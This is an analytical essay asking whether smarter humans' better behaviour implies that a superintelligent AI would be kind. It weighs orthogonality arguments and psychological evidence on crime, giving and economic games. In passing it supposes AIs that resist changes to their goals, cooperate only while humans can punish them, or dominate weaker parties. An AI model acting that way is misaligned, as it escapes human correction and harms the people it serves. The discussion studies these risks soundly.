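# Common-cause explanations for why smarter humans tend to behave better

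## The argument from kinder clever humans to kind machines

People who score higher on intelligence tests commit fewer violent crimes on average, and on several measures they also give more to charity and vote more often. Some writers take this pattern as grounds for optimism about artificial intelligence. They argue that if cleverer people are kinder, a machine much cleverer than any person should be kinder still. Whether that follows depends on what causes the pattern in humans and whether the same cause would operate in a machine.

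Some of the disagreement arises because words change meaning partway through an argument. *Intelligence* here means general cognitive ability, which test scores measure in people. In a machine, it means the ability to solve a wide range of problems. *Prosocial behaviour* means action that benefits others or the public at some cost to the person, whatever the motive. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), a study of how people treat chatbots, defines it more loosely as social behaviour that benefits others or society as a whole, with no mention of cost. *Benevolence* means caring about others' welfare for its own sake. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices to protect his reputation, behaves well without being benevolent.

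The inference itself is short:

1. Smarter humans behave better.
2. Their intelligence is the reason.
3. So a machine far more intelligent than any human would behave better still.

The argument starts from the statistical claim that smarter people tend to behave better, which could be true even if intelligence doesn't cause the better behavior. Even if it does, the conclusion also depends on intelligence having the same effect in machines and continuing to have it beyond the human range. Optimists usually want to conclude that the machines will be kind, which is a stronger claim than that they will behave better.

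Many people still expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Simon Myers and Jim Everett, 2026) reports nine experiments with 3,895 participants. In one, 362 people in Britain read about either a machine or a man whose intelligence rose from very low to superhuman after a breakthrough. The instructions defined intelligence purely as skill at reaching whatever goals the agent had. Participants still expected the more intelligent agent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair, and the expected change was about twice as large for the machine as for the man (1.07 against 0.56 on a standardised scale). This is evidence about people's beliefs, not about machines, but it shows how easily people move from "would understand morality better" to "would want to be moral", even when the definition of intelligence they are given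 doesn't support that inference.

### Why honesty might pay for a machine

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall makes the optimistic case at length in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*. Under the heading "Intelligence Is Good", he writes that criminality has a strong negative correlation with IQ and that almost all career criminals are poor and less intelligent. He argues that lying, cheating and stealing are beneficial only in the very short term, that the best long-run plan is to be honest and keep company with other honest people, and that smarter people are more likely to understand this.

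Hall supports the point about payoffs with World Bank figures from 2006, which put wealth per head at $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. About four-fifths of the wealth in rich countries is intangible, and this is split roughly evenly between education and skills and the value of institutions. The figures fit the idea that a society of trustworthy people is a good place to live. But they don't show what the mechanism needs, which is that a clever individual in such a society does better by being honest than by cheating carefully.

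Hall's other evidence is historical. Over forty thousand years, with essentially no change in their genes, people have gone from small tribes in more or less constant war to societies that span a continent and live mostly at peace. He claims that "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter". But "smarter" means something different here than it does in the crime statistics. Those compare people with higher and lower scores, whereas the history is about ideas that accumulate over generations while, by Hall's own account, inborn ability stays the same. Better laws and institutions could explain all of the historical improvement even if greater intelligence doesn't make a person kinder.

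Hall thinks machines would have further advantages. An AI with no fixed lifespan has more future to lose, and it cannot count on dying before someone finds it out. It would have no sexual jealousy. Its designers could leave out the deference to authority that the psychologist Stanley Milgram exposed in the 1960s, when ordinary people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to. It would also gain from trading with people far less able than itself, by the law of comparative advantage. Someone who can make eight widgets or four gadgets an hour still comes out ahead by buying gadgets from a neighbour who can make only one of either in that time. This last point proves less than it seems to, because the law shows that trading with the neighbour beats ignoring him but does not compare trading with taking over his workshop.

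Hall is much more cautious than his heading. He wrote that an AI without a conscience, by which he means both inborn moral machinery and an inherited ethic, would be a "superhuman psychopath", and he thought it almost certain that someone would build one, probably within two decades. He expected corporate AIs to be aggressive and selfish. He adds that any goal gives an agent a kind of self-interest, because resources held by others are not serving that goal. He also warns that AIs could differ in ability much more than people do, which could remove the evolutionary pressure towards reciprocal altruism, the trading of favours between parties who can return them. The bare three-line inference is therefore stronger than anything Hall defends. He gives AIs a very good chance of being more moral than humans, in a world where honest agents can find one another and designers have built in decent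 dispositions from the start.

### When good behaviour stops paying

The opposing case also starts from the worry about unequal abilities. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman (2010) examine three ways greater intelligence might improve behaviour. Good conduct may serve the agent's other aims, the agent may acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or it may come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is either insufficient or unlikely to occur in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers arrange for it.

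Good conduct can be a means to other ends. People cooperate because they expect something back, want a reputation that will bring cooperation later, or live among others who punish cheats. According to *Benevolence*, a LessWrong wiki article by Fox, such reasons hold for an AI only while humans are roughly its equals in power. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2010) summarises a talk in which Fox traced this kind of benevolence to the capacity to monitor, punish and reward, and used the human treatment of horses to illustrate what happens without that capacity. Hall would have little to object to here. Honesty is the best policy among agents who can penalise dishonesty, and his own warning about unequal abilities concedes that they may lose the power to do so.

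A lasting disposition to be trustworthy is harder to dismiss. If others can see an agent's real motives, this disposition may serve the agent better than calculating its advantage each time, because others will offer it deals that they would refuse to an agent that only calculates. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes how an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so. Hall hopes for something similar from AIs that can offer guarantees of their behaviour, much as open-source software does. But the incentive still comes from partners whose cooperation the agent needs, and a disposition to keep bargains with them falls well short of caring about everybody else.

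The remaining possibility is that an agent behaves well for gain at first and later comes to value others for their own sake. Fox's wiki article credits Kant with describing this shift in people. Fox thinks it is unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI, because an agent that changes its final goals generally lowers its chance of achieving its current ones. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would probably make fewer of them if it adopted a different goal, so it has a reason to keep the goal it has.

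Cannon agrees with Fox that designers should engineer benevolence carefully and not wait for it to emerge, but he finds this part of the reasoning weak. Humans and even existing computer programs have competing goals that adjust their behaviour to context, and he doubts that a mind too inflexible for that would count as superintelligent. The point about competing goals is fair, since an agent with a single clear goal has the most obvious reason to protect it. But competing drives could settle in many different ways, and Cannon lacks a reason to expect them to settle on kindness. He also answers the example of the horses by pointing to the growing influence of the animal rights movement, which may help the other side more than he intends. Horses still cannot reward or punish anyone, so their defenders are not acting in the hope of reward. They seem instead to be extending a sympathy that people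 already had to new cases.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a very short reply along these lines on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*. They allow that at least some people become kinder as they learn and reflect, but say this "looks like a contingent fact about us". They distinguish what an agent wants from what it wants to want. A short-tempered man, for example, may wish he were patient and work at it. They expect an AI's wishes about its own wishes to be as weird as the rest of its motives, so reflection would lead it somewhere weird too. If its overriding goal were to build tiny titanium cubes, greater intelligence would make it better at building them, and switching its goal to friendship or justice would not produce more cubes.

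This is hard to fault as a description of a cube-builder. But Yudkowsky and Soares offer no evidence for their claim that human moral growth is contingent. Because that claim is about people, evidence for or against it would have to come largely from psychology.

### What the orthogonality thesis rules out

The titanium cubes illustrate a more general principle, which Bostrom named the *orthogonality thesis*. He wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which an agent could apply to counting grains of sand as well as to curing disease.

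Bostrom grants that the orthogonality thesis has exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have the memory for complex motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goals, as long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this must say there are goals for which a human society could not design an efficient agent, even if it were highly motivated and had a million years and huge resources.

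The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Armstrong expressly declines to argue about how the two vary together over time. Height predicts shoe size even though a tall man can have tiny feet. Similarly, Myers and Everett rightly call a correlation between intelligence and kindness, in humans or in machines, fully compatible with the thesis. Nor can the thesis show that a kind superintelligence is improbable, since Bostrom limits it to logical possibility in a footnote.

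It is easy to overstate what the orthogonality thesis shows. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) discusses the idea that machines will be nicer because humans became nicer and less violent as they advanced, and treats orthogonality as a direct demonstration that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. This answers someone who thinks niceness must follow from intelligence, but not someone who is only extrapolating a trend. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to inferring "unfriendly AI is likely" from "unfriendly AI is possible". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) keeps to the modest reading that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare.

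The objections that deserve the most attention are about how likely the paperclip story is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls it highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence is value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for organisms, but engineers may produce intelligence in another way. Even if they don't, a mind that values its own survival does not necessarily value the survival of others.

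### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

An older argument for expecting a superintelligence to be good is that, if some acts really are wrong, it should be better than people at finding out which. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung sets out this argument and rejects it.

Dung's plain-language summary of the paper opens with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's claim that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis and that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria. Armstrong lists counterexamples, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare unit. Neither set of examples was systematically sampled, and many of the scientists who fled Hitler were Jewish and had reasons to leave that required no special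 moral insight.

The more careful version of the argument is that moral thinking draws on the same abilities as other thinking. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whom Dung discusses, hold that if humans can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well. Peter Railton, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to everything else depend on each other, so the moral part would be hard to remove without damaging the rest. Dung replies that an AI could understand morality without being motivated to act on it. A paperclip maximiser might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no wish to follow them, since its one final goal gives it no reason to revise that goal.

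This is convincing for a machine whose goal is already in place. But Railton's suggestion is about how abilities and values form during learning, and Dung is more tentative about that. He points to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to maximise a reward they specify. Systems can become very good at maximising almost any reward, including silly ones. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points. He says it is an open question whether the far broader abilities of a superintelligence could also grow out of almost any reward. He also allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI but not in humans.

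Dung also responds to an argument from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are. If objective moral truths exist and are knowable (moral realism without scepticism), and nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without feeling moved to do it (internalism), then a superintelligence would know the moral truth and be moved by it. Both realism and internalism have substantial support. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism, against 45% for its rival. But Dung argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist will say that it was not sincerely judging, but
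that would not make the machine any less dangerous.

Even a machine that found moral truth and obeyed it might not be good for humans. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) notes that neither philosophers nor the public agree on which moral code is best, and that the best current guesses are often incompatible with human interests.

The human evidence can't settle whether moral truths exist. Clever people might commit fewer crimes because they grasp moral truths, or because they have better jobs to lose, and the crime figures would look the same whether or not such truths exist. Researchers can investigate whether a change in intelligence changes behaviour, and in whom, without resolving that question.

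Aaronson's objection in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* is closer to being testable. It seems to him that if intelligence and goals were independent in practice, and not just in principle, no one could regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. One answer appears in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a page on the forum LessWrong. On this view, knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and most people already have some moral goals, such as sparing those around them from suffering. If so, learning would improve the conduct of humans but not that of an agent without such goals.

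### What might produce the human pattern

That answer is one of several possible explanations. Intelligence may have a *direct effect* on behaviour, for instance by making the later consequences of a theft easier to foresee. A *common cause*, such as a healthy and secure childhood, may improve both test scores and conduct. Intelligence may affect people's behaviour as it does only because of a *background condition*, the motives that nearly all humans share, especially sympathy. Cognition and empathy may have evolved together, so that human ancestors acquired more of both. Or the pattern may hold only within the narrow range of ability found in humans. More than one of these explanations could be true, and they don't all have the same implications for machines.

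## Checking which kinds of good behaviour go with intelligence

Good behaviour is only to a small degree a single quality, though the claim that smarter people behave better treats it as one. *Intelligence and Prosocial Behavior* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2012) cites a 1929 study in which 10,000 schoolchildren had different chances to be generous, such as donating to charity or finding stories and pictures for children in hospital. A child who was generous in one situation was only a little more likely to be generous in another, with a correlation of 0.23. A link between intelligence and one kind of good behaviour may therefore not hold for other kinds, so each needs its own evidence.

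Correlations run from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. For 0.23, that share is about 5%. This is small, but psychologists seldom find much stronger correlations for this sort of behaviour. When Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of how personality relates to generosity and cooperation in experimental games, the average correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.26.

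### Criminal offending

The strongest evidence concerns crime. In *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (2015), Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues studied Finnish men born in 1987, 21,513 of whom had taken an intelligence test during compulsory military service. They compared the men's scores, which were grouped into nine bands, with nine measures of offending from official records. By age 21, men in the bottom three bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction as men in the top three (quoted in Thompson, *Dull minds and criminal acts*, 2015). The gaps were about as large on the other measures. Verbal ability mattered no more than mathematical or spatial ability, although some researchers had expected it to matter more.

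Offending fell fairly steadily as scores rose, so the whole pattern cannot be due to a small group of men with very low scores. Stewart-Williams writes in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime* that the decline levelled off or even reversed slightly at the top, and that the lowest scorers often offended slightly less than the men one band up. Thompson suggests that some of the least able men live under the supervision of carers. Data on the least able are also incomplete because, as a commenter on Thompson's post points out, men whom the army exempted or soon sent home never took the test.

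The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* gives a correlation of about −0.20 between IQ and criminal behaviour. This can be consistent with a ratio of 3.6 if serious convictions are rare. Suppose that 2% of high scorers and 7.2% of low scorers had one. The ratio would be 3.6, but more than nine in ten men in each group would have none, so a man's score would be a poor guide to whether he was a criminal.

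The figures for violence are similar. Dolan (2026), in *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores*, describes a review of 131 studies by Ángel Romero-Martínez and colleagues. Across 33,118 people, they found correlations between −0.09 and −0.20 between IQ and behaviour ranging from poor anger control to physical assault. The link was mainly with reactive violence, meaning impulsive outbursts at a frustration or a threat, rather than with violence planned to get something. The finding is therefore of limited use in the argument about machines, because people who fear a superintelligent machine are worried about planned harm rather than impulsive outbursts.

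Stewart-Williams thinks that smarter offenders are probably better at evading arrest, but that this explains only part of the pattern in the crime figures. A simple calculation supports this. If high and low scorers were equally likely to commit a felony, and the courts convicted 60% of the low-scoring offenders, they would have to convict only about 17% of the high-scoring ones to produce the Finnish ratio.

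*The Role of Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors in Predicting Violent Recidivism* and *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* both report that the link between lower intelligence and offending also appears in surveys that ask people about their own offences, which don't depend on police records. Smarter respondents may admit to less, but the second paper also describes the link as stronger for violent and other severe crimes, which usually leave a victim who can go to the police. If the link existed only because smarter people were better at avoiding getting caught, it should be strongest for offences that nobody notices.

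### Self-reported helping

The evidence on everyday kindness is weaker, because much of it comes from questionnaires. In 2019 Qingke Guo and colleagues published a study of 518 undergraduates at two Chinese colleges. They measured the students' fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and asked them about their prosocial behaviour. The more intelligent students reported more of it (Tyshko, 2020, *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds*). They also reported more empathy and were more likely to think of being moral as central to who they were. The researchers concluded that empathy and this moral identity help explain why intelligence and helping go together.

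That conclusion is less certain than the link with intelligence, because the students were describing their own empathy, morality and helpfulness. Students who like to think well of themselves will score high on all three, so the scores would correlate even if those students never helped anybody. The link with intelligence is safer as long as clever students don't flatter themselves more than others do, but they may be better at spotting which answers look good.

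In *Ability and Trait Emotional Intelligence*, Babić Čikeš and Tomašić Humer (2023) gave 331 university students two tests of emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise and handle emotions, and also asked them to rate their own. Students who rated themselves highly reported more prosocial behaviour, but those who scored well on the tests did not.

Larger surveys have a related weakness. Elinder and Erixson note in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* that surveys generally find a positive relationship, and that it appears in many countries. But some of these surveys asked people how good they were at maths instead of testing them. People with a high opinion of themselves might rate both their maths and their behaviour highly, which could produce the correlation even if intelligence played no part.

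Questionnaires may also obscure a real link. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) compares several groups of people, including effective altruists, who try to help where it does the most good. Better reasoning mostly went with fair and effective attitudes and behaviour. Its links with ordinary self-reported helping were often weaker or even negative. One possible explanation in the paper is that reasoning matters for a particular kind of altruism and not for kindness in general. Another is that self-reports are the worse measure, in which case studies like Guo's could overestimate or underestimate the link.

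### Children's sharing

Researchers who distrust questionnaires can instead watch people divide something of value. Han and colleagues did this with schoolchildren in Beijing, using games played for tokens. In their first study, 131 children played a *public goods game*, in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot. Each child got ten tokens to exchange later for a gift, and could put any number of them on an imaginary magic table. The table multiplied the tokens by five and shared the result equally among six players. A computer played the other five, though the children thought they were playing with strangers in another room.

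Each token a child put on the table was worth five tokens to the group but only five-sixths of a token to that child, so giving helped the group but left the giver slightly worse off. If all six players gave everything, each would end with 50 tokens instead of 10. But a child who kept all ten while the others gave everything would end with nearly 52.

Children with an IQ of 120 or more gave 7.75 tokens on average, and those with an IQ of 100 or less gave 6.65. The difference was not statistically significant, and Han and colleagues concluded that smarter children do not act more prosocially in this game. That conclusion is too strong, because the top group contained only 12 children, and a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance in so small a sample.

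In the second, larger study, Han and colleagues compared the 80 highest scorers among 1,220 children with the 40 lowest scorers and 120 chosen at random from the middle. In the *dictator game*, one child divides a sum and the other has to accept the result, so a selfish child can safely keep everything. The high scorers gave 5.25 tokens, the middle group 5.00 and the low scorers 4.90, again with no significant difference. In the *ultimatum game*, the other child can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing. Offers were slightly higher in all three groups but still did not differ significantly between them.

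The groups differed only when the children switched roles and had to decide the smallest offer they would accept. The low scorers demanded 4.80 tokens, the middle group 3.86 and the high scorers 3.15. Han and colleagues counted a low demand as prosocial, and suggested that brighter children act more prosocially when a task is complicated enough for their ability to matter.

They also mention a simpler explanation. A child who refuses two tokens gets none, so a purely selfish player would accept a low offer. Refusing can be the more public-spirited choice, because the child gives up tokens and punishes a mean partner. Clever children looked nicer only in this game, where a selfish child who understood the rules would have looked nice too. However, the clever children did not keep more in the dictator game, where they could have done so at no risk, which is some evidence that they were not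 just being selfish.

### Adults in dictator and public goods games

Studies of adults playing these games have produced conflicting results, even on the direction of the link. According to Elinder and Erixson's literature review, higher scorers gave less in experiments by Ben-Ner, Kong and Putterman (2004), Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), and Cueva and colleagues (2016). Brandstätter and Güth (2002) and Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2013) found no link. Millet and Dewitte (2007) and Chen and colleagues (2013) found that higher scorers gave more.

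Even the positive results are complicated. Millet and Dewitte ran a public goods game with several rounds and classed the players as egoists, cooperators or altruists by how much they contributed. As Han and colleagues describe it, the altruists did better than the others on a difficult reasoning test, but the cooperators did no better than the egoists. If intelligence steadily made people more cooperative, the cooperators should have scored higher than the egoists. Millet and Dewitte proposed that generosity works as a *costly signal*. On their account, clever people can replace what they give away more easily, and the altruists gave a lot partly to advertise that ability.

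The disagreement may arise partly because mistakes in these games tend to look like kindness. The selfish choice is to give nothing, the least anyone can give, so any mistake makes a selfish player look more generous. A player who chose completely at random would give half on average. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) cites an experiment by Bao and Pei in which people who were less certain of their decisions contributed more to the public good. If less able players are more often confused, they will seem kinder than they are, and a study can find a negative link between intelligence and generosity that doesn't reflect players' motives.

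Playing several rounds can have the opposite effect. A contribution in the first round may encourage others to contribute in the second, so a clever and entirely selfish player has a reason to give early. The direction of the result could therefore depend on the number of rounds and how clear the instructions are.

Chance alone could also produce much of the conflict between studies. If the true correlation were 0.1, a study with 100 participants would get the direction wrong about one time in six. Listing studies by direction, as Elinder and Erixson do, gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one. The meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues avoids that problem but covers personality traits, not intelligence. Any link between intelligence and anonymous sharing is probably small, and its direction is unclear.

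### Charitable giving and what it costs

Outside the laboratory the results are more consistent. In Swedish government registers, for example, men who score 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) higher are about 40% more likely to have made a recorded gift to charity. Such records also remove the problem of exaggeration, which is serious for voting because people often tell survey researchers they voted when they did not.

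Elinder and Erixson count anyone who made at least one gift of 200 kronor, about $20, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a surgeon than for a cleaner. Counting gifts will therefore overstate the generosity of people with money, and intelligent people tend to earn more.

Money does seem to matter. Vanags, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences*, found that people with higher incomes were more prosocial across 76 countries. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, describes a review which found that people of higher social class were slightly more prosocial. The review's abstract, which the research digest IFP (2025) reproduces, attributes this to lower-class people facing a relatively higher cost of helping and feeling more deprived.

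Smarter people probably don't give more only because they are wealthier. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* (2023) cites a study in which people with better verbal ability were more likely to give, and gave more, even after the researchers adjusted for income, wealth, education, health and personality. This is some evidence that wealth isn't the only reason, but the adjustment is only as good as the measures of income and wealth, and verbal ability is only one part of intelligence.

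### Good conduct and good motives

Even perfect records of crime and charity would not show why people acted as they did. Stewart-Williams gives three likely reasons why intelligent people commit fewer crimes, none of which requires them to care more about others: they have more self-control, they are better at weighing long-term consequences against short-term gains, and they have better opportunities. He describes crime as a crude solution to problems that intelligent people can solve by other means.

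Some of those other means may also do harm. Criminal records cover only illegal harm that has been proved in court, so they leave out an executive who legally goes on selling a dangerous product, though he may hurt far more people than a man who robs a shop. Reaching a position like the executive's usually takes some ability. None of the crime studies counts this kind of harm, so the gap between high and low scorers in total harm done could be much smaller than the gap in convictions, or even reversed.

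Personality tests come closer to measuring motives. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* combines 143 studies of three traits that involve a disregard for the well-being of others. People high in psychopathy tend to lack remorse and empathy, those high in Machiavellianism tend to manipulate others and lack firm moral standards, and those high in narcissism tend to feel superior and want to dominate. Machiavellianism and narcissism each had a correlation of about 0.02 with intelligence, too small to distinguish from zero. Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.075 with intelligence across 34,253 people.

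Even this small link came mostly from the side of psychopathy that involves impulsiveness and law-breaking. The tendency to manipulate people with superficial charm was unrelated to intelligence. Since many psychopathy tests count a person's criminal record, the correlation partly repeats the finding about crime. The correlation was stronger, at −0.32, when the researcher pooled the raw data from seven of the studies, which covered 966 people. But these people had high psychopathy scores on average, and the researcher considers the result from more than a hundred studies more credible. If intelligent people stayed out of prison mainly because they cared more about others, they should score clearly lower on all three traits, and they do not.

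Some evidence does link intelligence to better motives. Guo's more intelligent students reported more concern for others and a better grasp of other people's points of view. Han and colleagues also cite a 1985 study by Bar-Tal and colleagues, in which the brighter ten- and eleven-year-olds had better reasons for helping, in that the wish to help came more from themselves, but did not help more often.

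### Intelligence and impressions of character

Researchers can also measure kindness by asking the people who see it. In their third study, Han and colleagues had 910 pupils in 24 classes name the three classmates who best fitted various descriptions of prosocial behaviour. These nominations correlated with test scores at 0.13. Han and colleagues consider the method relatively objective because it draws on what pupils see each other do from day to day. But pupils also know who is clever, which may affect whom they think of as kind.

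The experiments by Myers and Everett suggest that it could, since participants expected a more intelligent agent to be more moral. In one experiment with 695 participants, some read that experts had found a man or an AI to be either extremely high or very low in intelligence. The effect on how moral they expected the agent to be corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, well over twice the 0.13 found in the Beijing classrooms. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the experiment contrasted extremes and most pupils in an ordinary class are much closer together in intelligence. Pupils have also known each other for months or years, which should leave less room for guessing. Even so, the classroom correlation is small enough that such guessing might account for all of it.

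People also infer intelligence from morality, and when they judge humans this seems to be the stronger inference. In another experiment, with 739 participants, some read about a man who took a pill that greatly improved either his intelligence or his morality. The intelligence pill raised his moral rating by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, while the morality pill raised his intelligence rating by 0.55. People may therefore remember the kind people they have known as cleverer than they were. This makes personal experience, including that of writers on AI, poor evidence that intelligence and kindness go together.

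The bias might also affect the criminal records, because police officers and judges form impressions of people too. One commenter on Thompson's post, who claims to have a high IQ, says the police caught him committing crimes several times, but he mostly talked his way out of it and was never convicted. If articulate suspects seem more decent to officials, some of them will avoid a record that someone else would have received. This is another reason to think the Finnish figures overstate the difference in behaviour, though probably not by enough to remove it.

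### How well established each link is

The link between higher intelligence and less crime is firm but modest. It appears in both official records and self-reports, held across most of the range of ability in Finland, and is clearest for impulsive violence. The links with charitable giving and voting are also fairly secure, but it is less clear how much of the extra giving reflects a greater willingness to make sacrifices. Intelligent people may also help others slightly more in everyday life, but the evidence is mainly self-reports and the impressions of acquaintances who know how intelligent the person is. For anonymous sharing in games, even the direction of the link is uncertain. The idea that intelligent people have kinder motives has the weakest support, and optimism about machines depends most on that idea.

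## Setting out the possible explanations and what each would predict

In a LessWrong discussion about whether intelligence and goals are related in humans, one commenter rejected using crime statistics to draw conclusions about machines, and made a comparison with rockets. The commenter said that bigger rockets tend to be safer, and that the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, was less likely to blow up than the small rockets of start-up companies. But nobody would hastily build a rocket a hundred times the size of a Saturn V and trust it to be even safer.

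Another commenter replied that the rocket pattern arises because big rockets cost more to lose, so their builders spend more on testing them, whereas nobody tests clever brains more thoroughly than other brains. The commenter argued that if intelligence and goals are unrelated in machines, someone should explain why they seem to be related in humans.

It is fair to ask why large rockets have been reliable, although a passenger can decline to board the giant rocket without knowing. But the explanation affects what to expect from the giant one. If testing is the reason, then size does make rockets safer, because it makes their builders careful. In that case, the giant rocket is dangerous because its builders skipped the testing, and one that engineers had tested for years might be fine. So a real causal effect can disappear when a step it works through is missing.

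Someone else in the discussion suggested that intelligent people are nicer because they have better judgement and more self-control. This may well be right, but it assumes that people are already nice to somebody.

### Direct effects and common causes

Researchers often draw causal explanations as diagrams, with arrows running from causes to effects. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* (Rohrer, 2018) introduces these diagrams to psychologists with an example about education and income. Suppose people with a college degree earn $1,500 a week on average and people without one earn $700. The degree may cause the $800 gap. But intelligence may help people both to get degrees and to earn more, which could explain some or all of the gap. If intelligence explains the whole gap, getting a degree would not raise anyone's pay.

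One explanation is that intelligence itself affects behaviour, possibly through intermediate steps such as better foresight. Another is that intelligence and behaviour have a common cause, a third factor that affects both, in which case neither needs to affect the other.

The difference matters when someone changes intelligence from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this kind of change with a gas grill. Normally the gas and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If a cook instead pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, the meat will cook, but the gas knob will not turn. The cook has overridden the usual causes of the flame, so the change affects only what the flame causes.

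Engineers make a machine more intelligent with computing power and data, not with the genes, nutrition and schooling that affect intelligence in people. If good nutrition makes children both smarter and calmer, the machine does not get the calming effect. Greater intelligence could still improve the machine's behavior directly, but a human common cause could not, unless the engineers happened to supply something equivalent.

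Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, proposed that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or a third factor causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with his example of a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady often eat together. The food is tainted on one night in ten. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling seriously ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but the shared food raises this to 7.3%. Neither actor infects the other, so curing one would not help the other.

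Childhood exposure to lead may be a common cause of lower intelligence and worse behavior. According to *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*, children with more exposure have lower average IQs, and exposure also seems to make adolescents more impulsive, hyperactive and aggressive. But lead levels have a correlation of only about 0.15 with conduct problems. In the simplest case, a common cause produces a correlation between its two effects equal to the product of its correlations with each. Even if lead had a correlation of −0.3 with IQ, it would produce a correlation of only −0.045 between IQ and conduct problems, less than a quarter of the −0.20 reported between IQ and crime.

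The evidence on crime itself is also mixed. *The association between lead exposure and crime*, a systematic review, describes a study by Beckley in which people who had more lead in their blood as children had somewhat more convictions, but lead was not linked to violent offending. Lead alone therefore cannot explain why smarter people tend to behave better. A common-cause explanation needs either many such factors or a few much stronger ones, and researchers can look for them by comparing siblings, who share much of their upbringing.

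Reichenbach's principle also allows that behaviour affects intelligence. A well-behaved child may stay in school longer and get better test scores as a result. Like a common cause, this would not help the optimist, because in either case making a machine more intelligent would not improve its behaviour.

### Why a shared trait cannot produce a correlation

Something all humans have, such as a capacity for sympathy, cannot fully explain why intelligence and kindness go together in humans, though writers on AI sometimes offer it as the reason. Suppose the troupe's food were tainted every night. Each actor would be ill on 80% of nights, and both would be ill on 64%. But 64% is also what we would expect if the two illnesses were unrelated, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The food would make both actors ill without making their illnesses correlated.

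The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* notes that a common cause produces a correlation only if it is sometimes absent. It corrects the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who had presented an argument for the existence of atoms as a common-cause argument. Atoms are always present, so they cannot explain why two things vary together. Likewise, if everyone had exactly the same capacity for sympathy, that capacity alone could not explain why some people are both cleverer and kinder than others.

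Yet something everyone shares can still matter a great deal. In *Economic and social determinants of disease*, the epidemiologist Michael Marmot imagines a population in which everyone has smoked the same number of cigarettes. Researchers comparing individuals in that population would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer, because it would not explain why some people got the disease and others did not. The effect of sympathy could be similarly hard to detect in a study of ordinary people, because nearly all of them have some.

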